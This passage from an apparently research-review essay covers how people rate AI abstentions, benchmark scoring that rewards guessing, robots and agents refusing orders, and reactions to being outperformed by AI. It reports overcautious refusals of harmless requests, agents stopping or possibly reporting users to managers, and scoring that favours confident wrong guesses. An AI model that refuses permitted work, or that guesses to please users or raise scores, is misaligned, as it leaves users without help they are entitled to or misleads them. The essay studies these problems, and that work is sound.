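Every group that saw abstentions rated them lowest, well below wrong answers. Giving a reason raised their ratings when abstentions were rare, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when they were frequent. Even rare abstentions with a reason scored more than a point below wrong answers.

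Participants had some idea which answers were wrong. They rated the accuracy of correct answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and that of wrong answers at about 3.1. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depends on more than perceived accuracy, and that users may value getting a definite answer. However, 3.1 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so many participants probably thought the wrong answers were at least partly right. The results therefore show that people prefer an answer that may be true to no answer, but not that they would prefer one they knew to be false.

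The wording of the abstentions may also have lowered their ratings. "I'm unable to answer that question" could mean either that the AI lacks the knowledge or that it isn't allowed to reply. Some of the questions were about swallowing powdered glass or sobering up quickly, so participants could easily have taken the reply for a safety refusal. Giving a reason may have helped partly by ruling this out.

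Participants rated answers as equally accurate whether or not the system sometimes abstained, so admitting ignorance did not seem to earn more trust for the answers it did give. But participants had no reason to trust those answers more, because half of the answers were wrong in every group. If a system abstained mainly when it was likely to be wrong, its remaining answers would be more reliable, and users might notice over time.

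Participants gave individual abstentions the lowest ratings, but their overall evaluations of the system, which covered qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, did not differ detectably between the five groups. Afterwards, participants also tended to agree that it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information, with an average agreement of 4.12 out of 5, assuming that the published figure is the raw average.

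### Who minds an abstention

The need for cognitive closure is a person's desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured it with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". The gap in satisfaction between answers and abstentions was about 1.9 points whether people had a high or low need for closure, although the researchers had expected those with a high need to be especially dissatisfied with abstentions.

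People with a high need for closure (one standard deviation above average) rated the system that never abstained 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did. People with an average or low need did not rate them significantly differently. Those with a high need were also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, with an accuracy gap of 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for those with a low need. Making an assistant guess more often to please these users would therefore expose them to errors that they are less likely than others to notice.

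People's confidence in their own expertise also matters. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues studied whether people took an AI's advice, not how satisfied they were. Their 455 participants made eight financial decisions. For each one, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. The researchers told one group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and for this group it replied "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

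Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, those who had seen the AI abstain took its later advice 53.3 per cent of the time, compared with 38.2 per cent for those who had always received advice. For everyone else the figures were 68.1 and 73.4 per cent, not a significant difference. Acceptance declined among self-rated experts who always received advice, and abstaining seems to have prevented that decline. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that experts find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement. Those who had seen abstentions reported less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

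The two experiments' results are compatible. When the financial adviser abstained, people still had the option they had already chosen, whereas an abstention about spicy food left them without an answer. People may dislike an abstention and still be more open to the system's later advice.

### Questions that participants had not asked

Participants in the satisfaction experiment followed a script. They hadn't chosen the questions and had no stake in the answers, which could have made them more or less satisfied with abstentions than they would be in ordinary use.

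Someone who needs an answer may be more annoyed when an AI says it doesn't know, because they have to look elsewhere. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of an AI assistant for policy and development research. One user found the assistant very useful even when it said it didn't know. Another said that if it kept doing so, "I'm just going to go and use Google".

One study suggests that people are warier of an AI's answers when they are penalised for mistakes. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With access to this advice, participants almost stopped saying that they didn't know. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, yet were nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised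 wrong ones, participants sought and followed the advice less, and withheld judgement more often. The AI always gave an answer, so the results don't show how, with money at stake, people would rate an AI that said it didn't know.

### When guessing pays

The satisfaction ratings show what an assistant should do if its developer cares only about how users feel on reading a reply. Take the group that was kindest to abstentions, which saw two of them, each with a reason. Suppose the assistant is unsure of an answer and its best guess has a probability p of being right. The expected satisfaction from guessing is:

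3.77p + 2.99(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 1.91, while even a guess that is certain to be wrong scores 2.99, so the assistant should always guess to maximise its score. Making it better at recognising its own ignorance would not change this.

This changes if wrong answers have a cost. Suppose the assistant invents a salary for the warehouse job, and the applicant asks for that amount at her interview and embarrasses herself. Let c be the average cost of a wrong answer, measured in satisfaction points. The expected value of guessing is now 3.77p + (2.99 − c)(1 − p), which is higher than 1.91 only if:

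p > (c − 1.08) / (c + 0.78)

| Average cost of a wrong answer | Guess only if the chance of being right is above |
| --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | No minimum, always guess |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 83% |

With a cost of 5, for example, a guess with a 50 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.88, so the assistant should abstain. A guess with an 80 per cent chance is worth 2.61, so it should answer.

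The penalties for wrong answers are invented, and the larger ones stand for harm that a five-point scale can't express. Each penalty is an average over everyone who receives a wrong answer, including people who ignore it. If acting on a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 points but only one user in five acts on it, the average penalty is 2, and the assistant should guess whenever its chance of being right is above 33 per cent. If the assistant gives no reason for abstaining, abstaining is worth only 1.23, and it should never abstain unless the average penalty exceeds about 1.76.

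### Benchmarks that reward guessing

The tests that developers use to compare models create a similar incentive to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that could be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth might rate an abstention below an answer containing errors.

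Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 10 right. The model that guesses scores 70 points to the other's 60, despite giving 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the instructions how confident it should be before answering. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct one earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when t is 50 per cent, 3 when it is 75 per cent and 9 when it is 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, the guesser in the example would score 70 − 90 = −20, and the model that abstained would still score 60.

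*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the argument, calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations and recommends adapting existing benchmarks in this way. The analysis shows that the usual scoring favours guessing, but it does not show how much of the guessing in current models this scoring has caused.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) has since introduced a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as correct ones scores 0. At launch only four of 40 models scored above 0, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best scored 13. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Claude Fable 5.1 had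 the most correct answers (67 per cent), so the penalty changed which model came first. Claude Fable 5.2 has since answered 79 per cent correctly, according to Artificial Analysis.

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the same title as the 2025 paper, argued that separate tests of uncertainty would not be enough while the main scoreboards still rewarded lucky guesses. Artificial Analysis has partly met this objection. Its main index, an average of ten benchmarks, now includes a test of recalling facts without guessing, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

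A single penalty for wrong answers can't suit every use, however. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that if a wrong answer is penalized as much as a correct one is rewarded, a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. That standard may be fine for a quiz, but it is low for a question about a drug dose. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore aims to train a single model to follow whatever confidence threshold the user sets, which had proved difficult in earlier attempts.

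Users often can't tell when a model is guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 per cent of models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Hedges were a useful warning, since 64.0 per cent of hedged answers were wrong, but so were 40.2 per cent of unhedged ones. When a question left out information needed to answer it, only 5.7 per cent of answers mentioned the gap or stated the model's assumptions.

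## Why onlookers approve of machines that disobey

Chatbot Arena voters rarely preferred an ethical refusal to a normal answer. In experiments with robots, however, people usually trusted a machine more when it refused an order. The participants mostly watched someone else give the order, which was plainly a bad one.

### The blocked emergency exit

In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) asked volunteers from two US naval research centres to compare two imaginary warehouse robots. In the story, a remote worker tests the robots by telling them to move pallets. They behave identically until the worker tells them to put one in front of an emergency exit. One robot replies "Okay" and blocks the exit. The other apologises, explains that this would violate safety regulations, and doesn't move the pallet.

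The 55 participants who passed the attention checks rated both robots, and the one that refused scored higher on every trust scale.

| Measure | Scale | Obedient robot | Refusing robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intention to rely on it | 1 to 7 | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| Trust in its performance | 0 to 5 | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Trust in its morals | 0 to 5 | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| "Trustworthy" (one question) | 0 to 5 | 2.84 | 3.75 |

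A fourth scale, on which participants estimated how often various descriptions would fit each robot, showed the same pattern overall. But the refusing robot did worse on some items. Participants thought it less likely to follow directions and rated it 0.76 points lower for predictability on an 11-point scale. Predictability ratings varied so much that a gap this size could easily be chance, although Briggs and Wasylyshyn had found a similar one in an earlier study.

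Some of the refusing robot's advantage may have come from what it told the worker. Its biggest lead on the fourth scale, 4.16 points, was for providing appropriate information, and the obedient robot said only "Okay". The experiment had no robot that pointed out the exit and asked whether to go ahead, so it can't show whether people valued the refusal or the warning.

The order was also probably a mistake. Briggs and Wasylyshyn designed the story so that the machine has information that would lead the person to withdraw the order if they had it too. The refusal therefore partly corrects the worker and helps them do what they really want, whereas a chatbot that refuses a harmless request only gets in the user's way.

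### Care robots and moral disagreement

People also approve of disobedience when the person giving the order knows what they are asking for. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which about 2,000 people read about a patient in 2035 who refuses medication. A doctor has ordered a nurse, either a human or a robot, to make sure the patient takes it, but the nurse has reason to think it isn't absolutely necessary. Participants generally approved more of a nurse who respected the patient's wishes than of one who medicated the patient by force.

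Participants judged the robot more harshly than the human when both obeyed, but about equally when both refused. Laakasuo and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people blamed a military robot less than a human pilot for disobeying an order to launch a missile strike. People may therefore be at least as willing to accept disobedience from a machine as from a person when obeying would hurt someone.

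The stories encourage readers to sympathise with the patient, not the doctor. Laakasuo's team also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes about a robot that medicates a patient by force. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. The doctor's position resembles a chatbot user's, but nobody asked how the doctor would feel about a nurse who refused.

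Approval also depends on whether people share the machine's moral view. According to Briggs and Wasylyshyn, Malle and Phillips (2023) found that people trusted a robot more when its decision in a moral dilemma matched their own. If this explains approval, people who like a robot that refuses to medicate a patient do so because they would have refused too. They might distrust the same robot if it refused to help with something they consider acceptable.

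A good justification can make up for some of this distrust. In three experiments with 3,596 people, *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* found that robots regained trust when they said which norms or values their action had upheld. This worked better than explaining why they had acted, even when participants disagreed with the action. But the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that even people who agreed with an AI's moral decision expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human.

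### How harsh a refusal should be

Ryan Blake Jackson, Tom Williams and others have studied how a robot should word a refusal. In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Jackson, Wen and Williams proposed that a refusal should threaten the requester's face, or public self-image, in proportion to how wrong the request was. They showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student leaves the room, the other asks the robot either to give a hint or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot either asks a question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me", or rebukes the student by calling the request wrong.

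Participants thought the robot was too harsh when it rebuked the student for wanting a hint, and there was weaker evidence that they thought its question was too mild a response in the wallet case. The robot became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked the student over the hint. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot unsure how harsh to be should choose the gentler wording.

A larger experiment gave less support to the idea of matching. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study of 31 students, this time with 200 people online. They watched someone ask a robot to tamper with payment codes, help cheat on a task, join in bullying or play a prank on a teammate. The robot refused in one of four styles, which participants rated from 1 to 7.

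| Style of refusal | Appropriate | Likely to be effective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal, with apologies or appeals to rules | 6.14 | 5.13 |
| Blunt | 5.76 | 5.17 |
| Informal, appealing to friendship or approval | 5.24 | 4.63 |
| Hints and generalisations | 5.14 | 4.05 |

Mott and colleagues found that participants preferred direct refusals whatever the request. If matching a refusal's severity to the request mattered, blunt refusals should have done best for tampering with the payment codes and gentler ones for the prank. The researchers suggest that their requests may not have covered a wide enough range, but participants rated the tampering 6.52 out of 7 for wrongness and the prank only 3.57. Wording mattered in both experiments, but the evidence for clear and courteous refusals is stronger than the evidence for adjusting their severity.

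Current chatbots rarely use the style these onlookers liked best. They seldom cite rules when they refuse, and the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never apologise.

### Moral reasons and practical ones

Onlookers also want to hear the moral reason for a refusal. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues showed 97 Americans videos in which someone tells a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty or holds water or hot coffee. The task would be difficult for the robot, so there is both a moral and a practical reason to refuse. Each participant saw three of these requests and chose the best of four refusals to each.

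Of the 291 choices, 132 were for the moral reason alone, 126 for both reasons, 13 for the practical reason alone, and 20 for no reason. These preferences did not depend on how wrong or difficult the request was. Some participants thought mentioning the difficulty weakened the moral point, while others wanted to know what the robot could do. The researchers had already told participants about the robot's abilities, which may have made the practical reason seem less useful than it would be in real life.

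Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast, penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, but many of their requests were not obviously wrong, unlike pouring coffee on a sleeping person. A moral reason supports a refusal that people already agree with, but it can sound like an accusation when they think the request was fine.

### Onlookers and users

At least three things could explain why onlookers are more positive about refusals than users are. Onlookers lose nothing when a machine refuses. The story usually makes clear that the refusal is right. And they never see the machine refuse by mistake, so they have no reason to doubt its judgement.

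Suppose the applicant from the earlier examples becomes a warehouse supervisor and works with the robot that refused to block the exit, but the robot now also refuses one in five harmless orders. If 5 out of 100 orders would block an exit, the robot correctly refuses those 5 and wrongly refuses 19 of the other 95, so only 5 of its 24 refusals (about 21 per cent) are justified. An onlooker still loses nothing when the robot refuses. If that were the only reason onlookers approved of disobedience, they would approve of this robot as much as before. That seems unlikely, because most of the refusals they see are now unjustified.

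No published experiment seems to have tested such a robot. Briggs and Wasylyshyn suspect that enough mistakes could make people trust it less than one that always obeys, and they were collecting data on this. The closest evidence comes from Laakasuo's experiments, where participants approved less of the nurse's decisions, especially decisions to disobey, when the story described the nurse as making constant mistakes. They even preferred that an incompetent human nurse follow the order. They had no such preference for an incompetent robot, perhaps because they objected so strongly to a robot forcing medication on a patient.

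Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) assert in *When Robots Say No* that refusing too often erodes trust, but their simulation doesn't test this. The simulated robot gains trust through safe outcomes and explanations and loses it through safety violations, with no specific loss for refusing a harmless order.

The second hard case is a robot that refuses the supervisor's own order. A lorry is about to leave, and she tells the robot to put a pallet in front of the exit for five minutes. The refusal is still right, and she knows it, but now it delays her. She should approve of it if people approve of refusals simply because they are right, but resent it if they approve because the refusals don't inconvenience them.

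*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which a robot refused participants' own orders. Participants told the robot to knock down towers of drinks cans, and it protested when they chose the red tower, which they had just watched it finish building. If they insisted, it showed signs of distress, and it obeyed after three repeated requests. When the robot protested while other towers were still standing, nearly all participants chose those first. Of those who returned to the red tower, most repeated the order, but roughly a third to a half ended the task before the robot obeyed.

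So people do sometimes accept a refusal of their own order. But the researchers measured what participants did, not whether they approved, and some may have stopped out of pity or because they didn't care much about a tower of cans. The result is little evidence of how a supervisor with a lorry waiting would react to a refusal.

The chatbot experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that people can dislike a refusal even when they don't actually lose anything. Participants only imagined needing the answers, yet they rated direct refusals far below full answers. Unlike in the robot studies, the questions were mild and the researchers asked participants to imagine that the request was theirs. The contrast therefore probably depends more on whether the refusal seems justified than on whether people lose anything, but no one has varied both in the same experiment.

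The studies also measure different things. Briggs and Wasylyshyn asked about trust but not satisfaction, while Chatbot Arena users only choose the better response. A supervisor might be annoyed that the robot won't move her pallet but still trust it more around emergency exits.

The Georgia Tech Research Institute describes an older experiment in which people trusted a robot during a staged emergency, perhaps because they saw it as an "authority figure". In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. This research was about following a robot's guidance, but it is another reason not to assume that people who read about a robot will react like people who depend on one.

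### Agents that stop or object

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as sending emails or reorganising files. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that a good AI teammate must make decisions that depend on context, which may sometimes mean disobeying. The robot experiments suggest that people will welcome this when the danger is clear, but they don't show how often an agent can stop before its user gets tired of it.

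The person who gives an agent a task is in the supervisor's position. If the agent stops halfway, they may have to work out what it has done and finish the job themselves. Colleagues, customers and senior managers are often onlookers. A company could therefore find broad support for a cautious agent in a survey and still have employees who avoid using it.

Users are most likely to accept an agent's objection when it resembles the objection about the blocked exit. Someone who tells an agent to delete a folder containing the only copy of their accounts will probably be glad that it stopped. An agent that objects to the tone of a complaint letter is more like a chatbot that refuses a harmless request, because the user knows what the letter says and wants to send it anyway.

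An agent can also object without giving a final refusal. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* describes a robot that wouldn't walk off a table because there was nothing to support it. When the person said "I will catch you", it stepped off and the person caught it. An agent's user could similarly explain that the accounts are backed up elsewhere. But the robot had no way to tell whether the promise was true, and an agent that accepts any assurance would be easy to trick.

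Offering another way to do the task may help too. Kuzmenko and Shvai found that people rated refusals the most trustworthy when they came with an alternative, as when a robot won't lift an overloaded crate but offers to fetch a dolly. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2026) likewise report in *Beyond Justification* that constructive additions to a refusal may make a robot seem more trustworthy. Both studies are about robots. No 2026 experiment seems to have had people give a software agent their own work and rate the agent after it stopped or objected.

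Users may also worry about what an agent does after it refuses. About 20 of the 200 people in Mott's experiment raised concerns about the data the robot collected or who would see it, and some asked whether it would report the incident to a supervisor. An agent with access to a company's email could easily send such a report. An employee might accept its refusal to alter a payment record but stop using it for anything sensitive if they thought it might tell their manager.

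## How people react to an AI that does the work better than they do

People can rely on an AI that outperforms them and still dislike losing to it. The warehouse applicant sent the assistant's letter because it was better than hers, but that doesn't show how she felt about being outperformed. Polls showing that Americans are uneasy about the pace of AI progress don't measure that feeling either. Researchers have decades of evidence on whether people use a better performer, because they can watch what people do with good advice and where they put their money. They have much less evidence on how it feels to lose to a machine, and most of it comes from imagined or staged defeats.

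### Dropping a better forecaster

Simple statistical formulas have long matched or beaten experts at prediction, but few clinicians have used them. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 136 studies of health-related predictions. Formulas did better than clinicians in 64 studies, about as well in 64, and worse in 8.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced part of this reluctance to seeing the formula make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real past students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data. Some participants first made 15 forecasts themselves, some watched the model make 15, some did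 both and some did neither. The first three groups saw the true result after each forecast. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

Participants who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it. Their average confidence in it was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among those who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not detectably lower their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to driving, where people usually shrug off picking a slow route themselves but may stop trusting a satnav that picks one.

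The model did better than people in all five of the team's studies. In the two that asked participants to rank US states by airline passengers, its average error was about half theirs. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 per cent saw the model do better, but even they were generally less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it forecast. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster bet on the human.

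### The cost of trusting oneself

In the admissions experiment, participants earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Over ten forecasts, using the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Choosing their own forecasts therefore cost them an average of 40 cents, or 22 per cent of the $1.78.

The same figures suggest why people don't easily learn this from experience. By the bonus standard, the model got about 18 forecasts in 100 right and the participants about 14, so anyone watching the model saw it miss more than four times out of five. Luck also made the gap hard to see. The difference in earnings over ten forecasts had a standard deviation of $1.52, nearly four times its average. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, a participant's own forecasts would earn more than the model's in about 28 per cent of batches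 of ten, the same in 25 per cent and less in 47 per cent, so more than half of the people who relied on their own forecasts would see no loss. Assuming average skill and independent batches, about one person in six would still be ahead after 100 forecasts, when the expected loss is $4.

Small losses add up when forecasting is part of a job. Suppose the applicant becomes a supervisor and predicts how many pallets will arrive each day so that she can book staff. Her forecasts are off by 26.6 pallets on average and a forecasting system's by 22.1, the same gap as between the average errors in the experiment. If each pallet of error costs £5 in idle time or overtime, using her own forecasts costs £22.50 a day. She would hardly notice that amid normal daily variation, but over 250 working days it comes to £5,625.

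An easier task can make people trust themselves even more. In another of the studies, some participants earned the bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the actual result. The wider target made both their own forecasts and the model's more likely to qualify, but participants became more confident only in their own and chose the model less often.

### When people prefer the algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often favour advice from an algorithm. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance between it and their first estimate. Within each task, everyone's advice was an average of other people's estimates, but only some participants were told that it came from an algorithm.

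| Task | Weight when labelled "algorithm" | Weight when labelled as from people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing someone's weight from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
| Forecasting a song's place in the charts | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting whether one person will find another attractive | 38% | 26% |

In the first task, the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164. At these averages, someone who first guessed 183 would revise to 174 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm and to 177 if they thought it came from people. Their estimate would be more accurate with the algorithm label, but in both cases moving closer to the advice would have improved it further.

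Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction task, and the researchers wrongly expected people to give the algorithm less weight. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not yet seen the model make mistakes either preferred it to the human forecaster or had no clear preference, although other papers had often cited those experiments as showing a general distrust of algorithms.

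Another part of the explanation is that people favour their own judgement over anyone else's, so some of what looks like distrust of machines is ordinary overconfidence. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people who had seen no forecasts. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent tied their bonus to the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was their own estimate.

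Seeing an AI make mistakes doesn't always discourage people from using it, however. Ahn and colleagues had about 1,500 people predict whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and could then revise their own. Those who then learned what each couple had decided relied on the AI more than those who never found out, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Explanations of how the AI reached its predictions had no reliable effect.

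The difference may come from how much control participants had. Dietvorst's participants had to let the model make all ten paid forecasts or none, while Ahn's could take some of the AI's advice and ignore the rest. The airline results show that people will also hand over a decision entirely, at least before they have seen the algorithm fail. People may mainly want to keep control of an algorithm after they have seen it make mistakes. That would fit all three sets of results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish it.

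Whether people prefer an AI also depends on the task. According to Logg and colleagues, earlier studies found that people relied on friends more than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes. In medicine, patients preferred a human when both providers had equally good records, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew it performed better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reported this in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, after re-examining data that seemed to show that patients always want a human. A summary of a good record may reassure people more than watching the same performance, because the summary hides the individual mistakes.

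*In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that, across a range of settings, people split about equally when they simply choose between a human and an algorithm. Many move towards the algorithm when they learn something about it, but many don't.

### Experts and good advice

Specialists seem especially reluctant to use a better forecaster. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation and forecasting tasks to members of the public and to US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals largely ignored both. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Only 70 professionals took part, and the questions covered Tesla's sales as well as world affairs, so the study is limited evidence about experts working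 in their own field.

People partly hold on to their own views even when they get very good advice. *Do I want to work with this AI?* (Asbach, 2024) describes an experiment in which 605 people forecast demand for ten products and could revise their forecasts after seeing advice from a superior algorithm. Following the advice completely would have been best. On average, participants moved their forecasts 51 per cent of the way towards the algorithm's, or 69 per cent when the advice came with a persuasive message. The message seems to have worked partly by raising trust in the algorithm.

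### Using language models

People also make the opposite mistake and trust language models too much. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people tended to adopt AI answers without thinking critically about them. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and considerably less accurate when it was wrong. Unlike the people who watched Dietvorst's model, chatbot users rarely see a tally of the AI's errors, which may be one reason they don't distrust it in the same way.

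But people don't always defer to chatbots. In a study covered by PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, people working with an AI scored lower on average than the AI did alone. They sometimes accepted its wrong answers and sometimes overrode its right ones. To improve on an AI, a user has to fix more mistakes than they introduce. The participants also overestimated their scores, so they may not have known that the AI would have done better without them.

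Groups can also waste good advice. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) found that teams with an AI member made better decisions than all-human teams when knowledge about the problem was centralised in the AI. When the AI's knowledge was uneven, team members mistrusted it, used its information poorly and did no better than all-human teams.

### Losing to an AI

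In *Can superior AI performance in unrelated tasks reduce people's willingness to collaborate*, Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2025) asked 797 people to imagine finishing a poker tournament in which they had done either as well as their opponent or worse. The opponent was a human for some participants and an AI for others. Participants then said how willing they would be to work with this opponent on an unrelated task.

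Participants preferred an AI partner to a human one, whether or not that partner had beaten them as an opponent. But those who imagined losing to the AI were less willing to work with it than those who imagined matching it. Asbach's dissertation reports that they also trusted it less to mean well, to be honest and to be competent. The drop in trust in its competence is odd, because the AI had just shown more skill than they had. In *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, one of the researchers suggests that defeat brings envy and self-doubt, which affect how people see the winner.

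The choice of game may have influenced the result. Poker rewards bluffing, so an AI that wins may seem like a good deceiver, and people could doubt its honesty even if their pride isn't hurt. This wouldn't explain why they thought it less competent. An experiment with chess would help separate the two explanations, ideally with real games, since people may misjudge how they would feel about losing.

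At work, a machine that outperforms a person can also threaten their income. *Beaten by a bot?*, by Zhao, Leonardelli and Zhang, describes five experiments with more than 2,500 people in China and Canada. Participants who imagined getting lower performance ratings than robots felt that their jobs were at greater risk, and reported less job satisfaction and less commitment to the company. Making the robots look more human did not reduce these effects.

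Imagining being rated lower than human colleagues also hurt morale, and it made people feel threatened by robots. Leonardelli suggests that a poor rating makes workers feel replaceable, so robots seem like a plausible replacement. When participants imagined that the company would assess and reward them as part of a human-robot team, the comparison no longer damaged their attitudes to work, but they still worried about losing their jobs.

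In another experiment, participants played a visual puzzle game against a supposed AI and were then told that they had won or lost, according to *Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI*, a summary of the research by the company OwnYourAI. The researchers had made up the completion times.

| Measure | After winning | After losing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sense of agency | 5.00 | 4.06 |
| Confidence at this task | 3.63 | 3.30 |
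| General confidence | 3.73 | 3.80 |
| Anxiety about AI | 2.34 | 2.40 |

Losing moderately lowered people's sense of agency (d = 0.59), the feeling that they can control their actions and get the results they want. They also felt slightly less able at the task, but their general confidence did not change detectably. The researchers argue that losing makes people anxious indirectly, by reducing their sense of agency and their confidence at the task, although anxiety about AI did not change detectably in the direct comparison.

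As summarised, the experiment compared only winners with losers, and everyone believed they were playing an AI. Losing to a person, or just doing badly, might have lowered the losers' sense of agency just as much.

Being outperformed by an AI can also motivate people. In two earlier experiments, one using a test of mental control and the other an intelligence test, participants believed that an artificial agent had done better or worse than they had. Those who thought the agent had done better improved afterwards, as long as it did not make them feel uncomfortable or threatened. They may have tried harder, but the experiments did not measure effort. People who feel threatened by an AI may therefore not get the motivation that a strong rival can provide.

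### AI work that makes people more confident

Seeing an AI's work can also make people think better of their own abilities. *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports experiments with 6,801 people in the United States and Britain. In a typical experiment, everyone saw the same piece of work, but half read that an AI had made it and half read that another survey participant had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could do better.

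| Work shown | Labelled as by an AI | Labelled as by a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| Short story | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 |
| Factual paragraph | 3.05 | 3.03 |

Participants felt more confident that they could outdo a poem by Robert Frost when they thought AI had written it. Labeling the factual paragraph as AI-written made no difference to their confidence. Participants thought AI was worse than people at creative work but about as good at explaining facts, which suggests that they felt more confident when they considered their competitor less able.

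The extra confidence had some effect on behaviour. When participants believed they could write a story of their own afterwards, 23.5 per cent of those who had read a story attributed to AI were willing to, compared with 14.5 per cent of those who had read the same story under a person's name. In the cartoon experiment, people who had seen an "AI" caption rated their own captions as funnier, but three judges who didn't know which caption each person had seen found no difference.

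These participants didn't believe the AI was superior, so they were not enjoying its superiority. In one experiment, Reich and Teeny varied both the caption's quality and its label. People's confidence averaged 4.11 after a weak caption and 2.71 after a good one. This gap was more than three times the effect of the label. A good caption lowered their confidence whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. Their confidence also fell when the researchers described the creator, human or AI, as having more emotional depth or authenticity.

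The boost could therefore disappear if people come to see AI as creative. Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025, and people who have since used stronger models may think differently. But in one experiment, people's familiarity with AI had no detectable effect on their confidence, so familiarity alone may not change a low opinion of AI's creativity.

### When a better performer becomes a rival

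The psychologist Abraham Tesser's theory of self-evaluation maintenance explains why another person's success is sometimes painful and sometimes pleasant. It hurts most when the person is close to us and the activity matters to our view of ourselves. When the activity doesn't matter to that view, their success can make us proud. A keen amateur pianist may envy a sister who plays better, but be delighted when she wins a sailing race.

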